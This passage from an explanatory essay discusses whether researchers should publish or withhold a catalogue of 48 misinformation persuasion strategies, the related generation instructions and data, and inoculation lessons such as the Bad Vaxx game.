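It is also unclear which strategies persuade anyone. *Understanding the impact of persuasion techniques in climate change mis- and disinformation* notes that research on the causal role of persuasive communication in misinformation is limited. Guo and colleagues didn't test the strategies individually. A strategy may be common because it works, because it is easy to use, or because fact-checkers are more likely to pick claims that contain it.

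### Publishing or withholding the material

The main argument for publishing the strategies is that people can't learn to recognise techniques that researchers keep secret, and other researchers can't properly check a lesson they haven't seen. Much of the material is already public. Of the 23 persuasion techniques in an established list for news, 20 have at least a partial counterpart among the 48 strategies, and Modzelewski and colleagues released their prompts, code and data.

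Some public lessons have people practise deception. *Psychological inoculation improves resilience to and reduces willingness to share vaccine misinformation* describes Bad Vaxx, a free online game. In its "evil" version, players help four characters, including a fake expert, spread false claims about vaccines. Other lessons teach techniques without producing falsehoods that someone could reuse. The videos in *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* use humorous, fictional examples with no political content.

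The case for restricting the material is that organising tactics can make them easier to use, even if none is new. A deceiver can give a model a file of instructions immediately, whereas teachers have to reach readers individually, and the benefit to those readers is still uncertain. Someone could also train a model for deceptive persuasion on hundreds of thousands of labelled claims.

Guo and colleagues withheld the labelled claims, the strategy briefings, the instructions for generating claims with the strategies, and the 2,000 generated claims. Researchers can request these materials, and the team will consider their credentials, purpose and commitment to reducing misuse. The team plans to publish the combined results, the ratings and the 280 claims from the first experiments, 240 of which are false. The paper defines all 48 strategies and gives their frequencies, so the restrictions mainly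 limit access to ready-made tools.

Withholding the generating instructions and the 2,000 claims is easy to justify because a teacher needs neither. Wang and colleagues had similar concerns about misuse of MANYFAKE. The decision about the briefing is harder to defend, because the briefing is the part that readers and moderators could use, and a deceiver could reconstruct much of it from the published definitions.

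A simpler briefing that leaves out which strategies appear together might be a reasonable compromise. In the test with simulated judges, describing the strategies without the reminder lowered belief in false claims by 0.37 points. Three alternative versions, two of which left out the information on combinations, lowered it by 0.25 to 0.38 points. Those judges saw only false claims, so a trial would need to include true claims and human readers. If the simpler briefing also worked in that trial, researchers could publish definitions, harmless examples and the reminder, and restrict access to the data on combinations.
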